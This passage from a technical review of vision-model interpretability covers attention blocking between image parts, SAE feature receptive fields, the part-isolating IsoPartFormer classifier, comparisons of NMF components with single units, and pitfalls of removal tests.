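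A low score could also mean that the attributes occur together in nature, since many birds have heads and wings of the same colour. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with attention between parts blocked in every layer, so that no information could pass from one part to another. With DINOv3, specificity rose from 0.019 to 0.070 on birds. It rose from 0.036 to 0.266 on photographs of faces, where attributes such as a hat and a smile are less closely linked. Specificity rose in every network they tested with and without blocking, but sometimes only slightly, as with MAE, where it rose from 0.033 to 0.040 on birds.

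They also tested chest X-rays by checking whether the part that most strongly predicted a medical finding overlapped the region radiologists had marked for it. In a network trained on X-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases normally and in 62% when attention was blocked. Mixing between parts explains some of the misplaced evidence, but much of it remained when attention was blocked.

Blocking the mixing of information between image regions can improve the parts a model discovers. If a model can predict wing colour from tokens over the tail, training does little to make it mark the whole wing. Aniraj and colleagues added a second stage that receives only the pixels inside each discovered part. Agreement between the parts and annotated bird keypoints, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose from 50.3 to 73.9. They merged the keypoints into the same groups as the training attributes, which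 favours their method, but the version without the second stage had the same advantage.

### Tracing what activates a component

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested the cause claim for SAE components. They trained SAEs on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer. They then traced a component's activation at one position back through the SAE and the transformer to estimate how much each image patch contributed to it. They call the resulting map the component's effective receptive field.

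One component, named "Despair", was most active on a bare patch of floor. The map attributed this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph, and the component was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation would have named it "floor". Another component seemed to represent an open mouth but was active only when eyes and a nose were also present.

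To check the maps, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches of the photograph in order of credit. This restored the component's activation much faster than adding patches in order of how active the component was on them. Even for components that seemed active in the right place, ordering by credit worked slightly better. The test shows that the credited patches are nearly enough to activate the component, but not that they are necessary. A mostly blank image is also unlike anything in the network's training data.

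They then looked at the first 100 components in each layer and counted those whose activation and credit maps clearly disagreed. Such components were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, near the end of the network, at about 14%. This suggests that where a component activates is a reasonable first guess at what activates it, even in late layers. However, the researchers judged the maps by eye, and they could easily have missed a "head" component that gets a third of its activation from the body. The study also doesn't show whether the network relies on these components, because it traces what activates a component and not what the component does afterwards. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also separates CLIP's SAE components into those that encode local information and those that capture the wider image.

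### Encoding each part alone

A different approach is to build a classifier in which the cause of each part's evidence is known. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, published in November, do this with a model called IsoPartFormer:

1. Separate the object from the background and divide it into six coarse parts, each with smaller sub-parts (16 in total). This step uses DINOv2 features and no part annotations.
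2. Pass each coarse part's patches through a vision transformer alone, with all other patches removed. The last four of its 40 blocks are trained on parts in isolation.
3. Pass each of the 15 pairs of coarse parts through these four blocks together, so that the model can also use combinations.
4. Compare every part and pair with a learned example, or prototype, for each category, and add up the results.

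The parts and pairs form a graph, with parts as its nodes and pairs as its edges. Part k contributes

s·wₖ·(cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1)

to a category's score. Here fₖ describes the part, Pₖ is the category's prototype for it, cos measures how closely their directions agree, wₖ is the part's share of the object's area, and s is a learned constant. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything else lowers the score. A head that fills 20% of the bird and has a cosine of 0.9 contributes 0.2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.02, multiplied by s. Once the division into parts is fixed, no pixel outside the head can change this number.

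On the CUB bird photographs, IsoPartFormer was 91.9% accurate, compared with 92.6% for the same model with attention across the whole image. On aircraft, isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Isolated parts can therefore contain nearly all the information needed to tell similar birds apart, at least in a network trained to use them.

Tomczyk and colleagues also encoded the regions of existing part-based classifiers in isolation. The table gives accuracy on CUB in percent.

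| Classifier | Normal | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, because these networks had not been trained on isolated parts. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so much of its loss probably came from the unfamiliar input. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against treating the loss as the share of the decision that comes from outside the parts. ProtoViT's loss is harder to explain this way. Its regions cover only 16% of the image, and accuracy was 22.3% even when the network was given all of them together.

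A pixel test also works on networks without isolated input. Replacing a part with its average colour left 66% to 86% of the original evidence at that position in the four existing classifiers, and 5.9% in IsoPartFormer. That 5.9% can only come from the coloured patch itself.

One result resembles the gull example. With a larger backbone, the classifier by Zhu and colleagues recognised 90.0% of birds from the background patches alone, but only 9.3% from the foreground patches alone. With normal attention, it was about 90% accurate when it read its decision from the foreground tokens. Its explanation would therefore point to the bird, although the evidence came from the background patches. It is surprising that habitat alone could identify 90% of birds among 200 species. Some background patches may show the bird, because the classifier itself sorts patches into foreground and background, but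 the evidence would still come from outside the region it marked.

### Faithful regions that are only roughly parts

IsoPartFormer's explanations are accurate about which region supplied the evidence, but the regions match named parts only moderately well. Measured against the 15 bird keypoints, its 16 sub-parts had an NMI of 68.6 and an adjusted Rand index of 51.0. The six coarse parts used in the explanation scored 56.8 and 29.2. PDiscoFormer's 16 parts matched the keypoints better, at 73.4 and 55.8, although its explanations were less reliable than IsoPartFormer's.

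Six regions can't separate 15 keypoints, so some of the gap is unavoidable. With eight coarse parts, the scores rose to 68.9 and 47.3, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%. Eight parts seem the better choice for someone who wants to interpret the explanation in terms of anatomy.

The guarantee also depends on the division into parts, which the model computes from the whole image. When the researchers replaced the background with one from another photograph but kept the division fixed, the evidence from the parts didn't change. When they let the model divide the new image itself, its prediction changed for 21.5% of photographs, compared with 18.5% for the version with full attention. So the background can still affect the decision by changing where the parts begin and end.

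A further test makes it unlikely that the shapes of the parts also carry evidence. When every part was painted in the average colour, leaving only the outlines, the network identified 0.7% of birds from the isolated parts, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The version with full attention identified 37.5%.

These results show what a specially built classifier uses, but they don't show that an ordinary network relies on the parts NMF or an SAE finds in it.

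### Do components matter more than units?

Colin and colleagues measured how much the network relies on the same NMF components and units that they showed to people. In the 2024 version of the study, *Local vs distributed representations*, they set one component or unit of ResNet50 to zero and recorded how far the category's score fell, averaged over the 300 images that most activated that component or unit. Zeroing a component lowered the score significantly more than zeroing a unit, and the difference grew in deeper layers. They concluded that the network relies more on the components.

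The March 2026 revision no longer supports such a general conclusion. Components had a small but significant advantage over units in VGG16 (p = 0.001), but the difference was not significant in ResNet50 (p = 0.36). Colin and colleagues now describe components as at least as relevant to decisions as units. That is slightly too strong for ResNet50, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the two are equal.

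The revision uses a different measure, gradient × input. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an activation increases slightly, and multiplying it by the activation estimates the activation's contribution. If the score depends on the activation in a straight line, this gives exactly the same answer as setting the activation to zero. Otherwise the two can disagree in either direction. Here are two examples with an activation a = 5:

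| Score | Fall when a is set to 0 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| min(a, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| max(a − 4, 0) | 1 | 5 |

The statistical comparison also changed. The 2024 version compared all the components with all the units as two groups, while the revision compares each component with the unit it came from. Pairing usually makes a consistent difference easier to detect, so it doesn't obviously explain why the advantage in ResNet50 disappeared. The change of measure is a more likely reason, but the revision doesn't discuss the earlier result, and only applying both measures to the same components would show which explanation is right.

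The 2024 result also had a simpler possible explanation. A typical component involves well over a hundred units, so setting it to zero usually changes the layer more than setting one unit to zero does. That difference alone could explain the larger effect on the score, even if components describe what the network computes no better than single units do.

Neither version tested whether the components stand for parts. Collins and colleagues had compared NMF components with part outlines, but they didn't measure how the components affect decisions. Nobody appears to have taken one set of NMF components and tested where they fall in the image, whether they can change a decision, and how much the network relies on them.

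### What removal tests add and how they mislead

Gradient × input estimates the effect of removing a component, whereas a removal test measures it. To test a "head" component fully, a researcher would first change the head's pixels and measure the component, then change the component and measure the score. In the second step, the researcher would also need to change other components of similar strength for comparison, because almost any large change to a layer will affect the output.

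The meaning of a removal test also depends on what the researcher removes and from which network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the regions where selected SAE components were active reduced a classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions. This is good evidence that the regions matter, but the blur affects everything the network computes from them, not just one component. The study also found that single components were not clean, independently decisive causes. In the removal test by Pardyl and colleagues, the four largest contributions made up 56% to 100% of the total fall in the score, but this measures reliance in the small transformer they added, not in the original network.

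Removing a unit can also create activations that never occur normally. Suppose two units, a₁ and a₂, have equal values for every photograph, and a later unit computes max(a₂ − a₁, 0). This later unit is always zero, so it never affects a real decision. If both units have the value 5 and a researcher sets a₁ to zero, the later unit becomes 5 and may change the score a lot. The researcher would conclude that the network relies on a₁, when the effect comes from a path that is normally inactive.

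*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This shift can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden routes like the one in the example and make a false explanation appear correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes two remedies. One replaces the activation with its value from another image, and the other chooses the replacement that distorts the output least.

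Replacing a unit's value with its value from another image can still produce an impossible combination. If a₁ is 2 in the other image, the pair (5, 5) becomes (2, 5), but the two units must be equal. Removing a component that contains both units equally would turn (5, 5) into (0, 0), which keeps them equal. A well-fitted component may therefore be safer to remove than a single unit, though removing a badly fitted one can still produce unnatural combinations.

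Edits to pixels have the same problem. When a part was replaced with its average colour, the evidence PDiscoFormer assigned to its position was 66% of the original, but when the part was blurred, it was 108%. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of edit before drawing a conclusion.

A removal test can also miss parts that the network relies on. If the score is the larger of the head evidence and the wing evidence, and both equal 4, removing either one changes nothing. Replacing a part with contrary evidence is a stronger test. In 60 photographs that IsoPartFormer classified correctly, removing a single part changed the prediction in 2% of cases. Replacing it with the same part of a bird from the second most likely species changed the prediction in 14% of cases, and for the breast and belly the figure was 60%.
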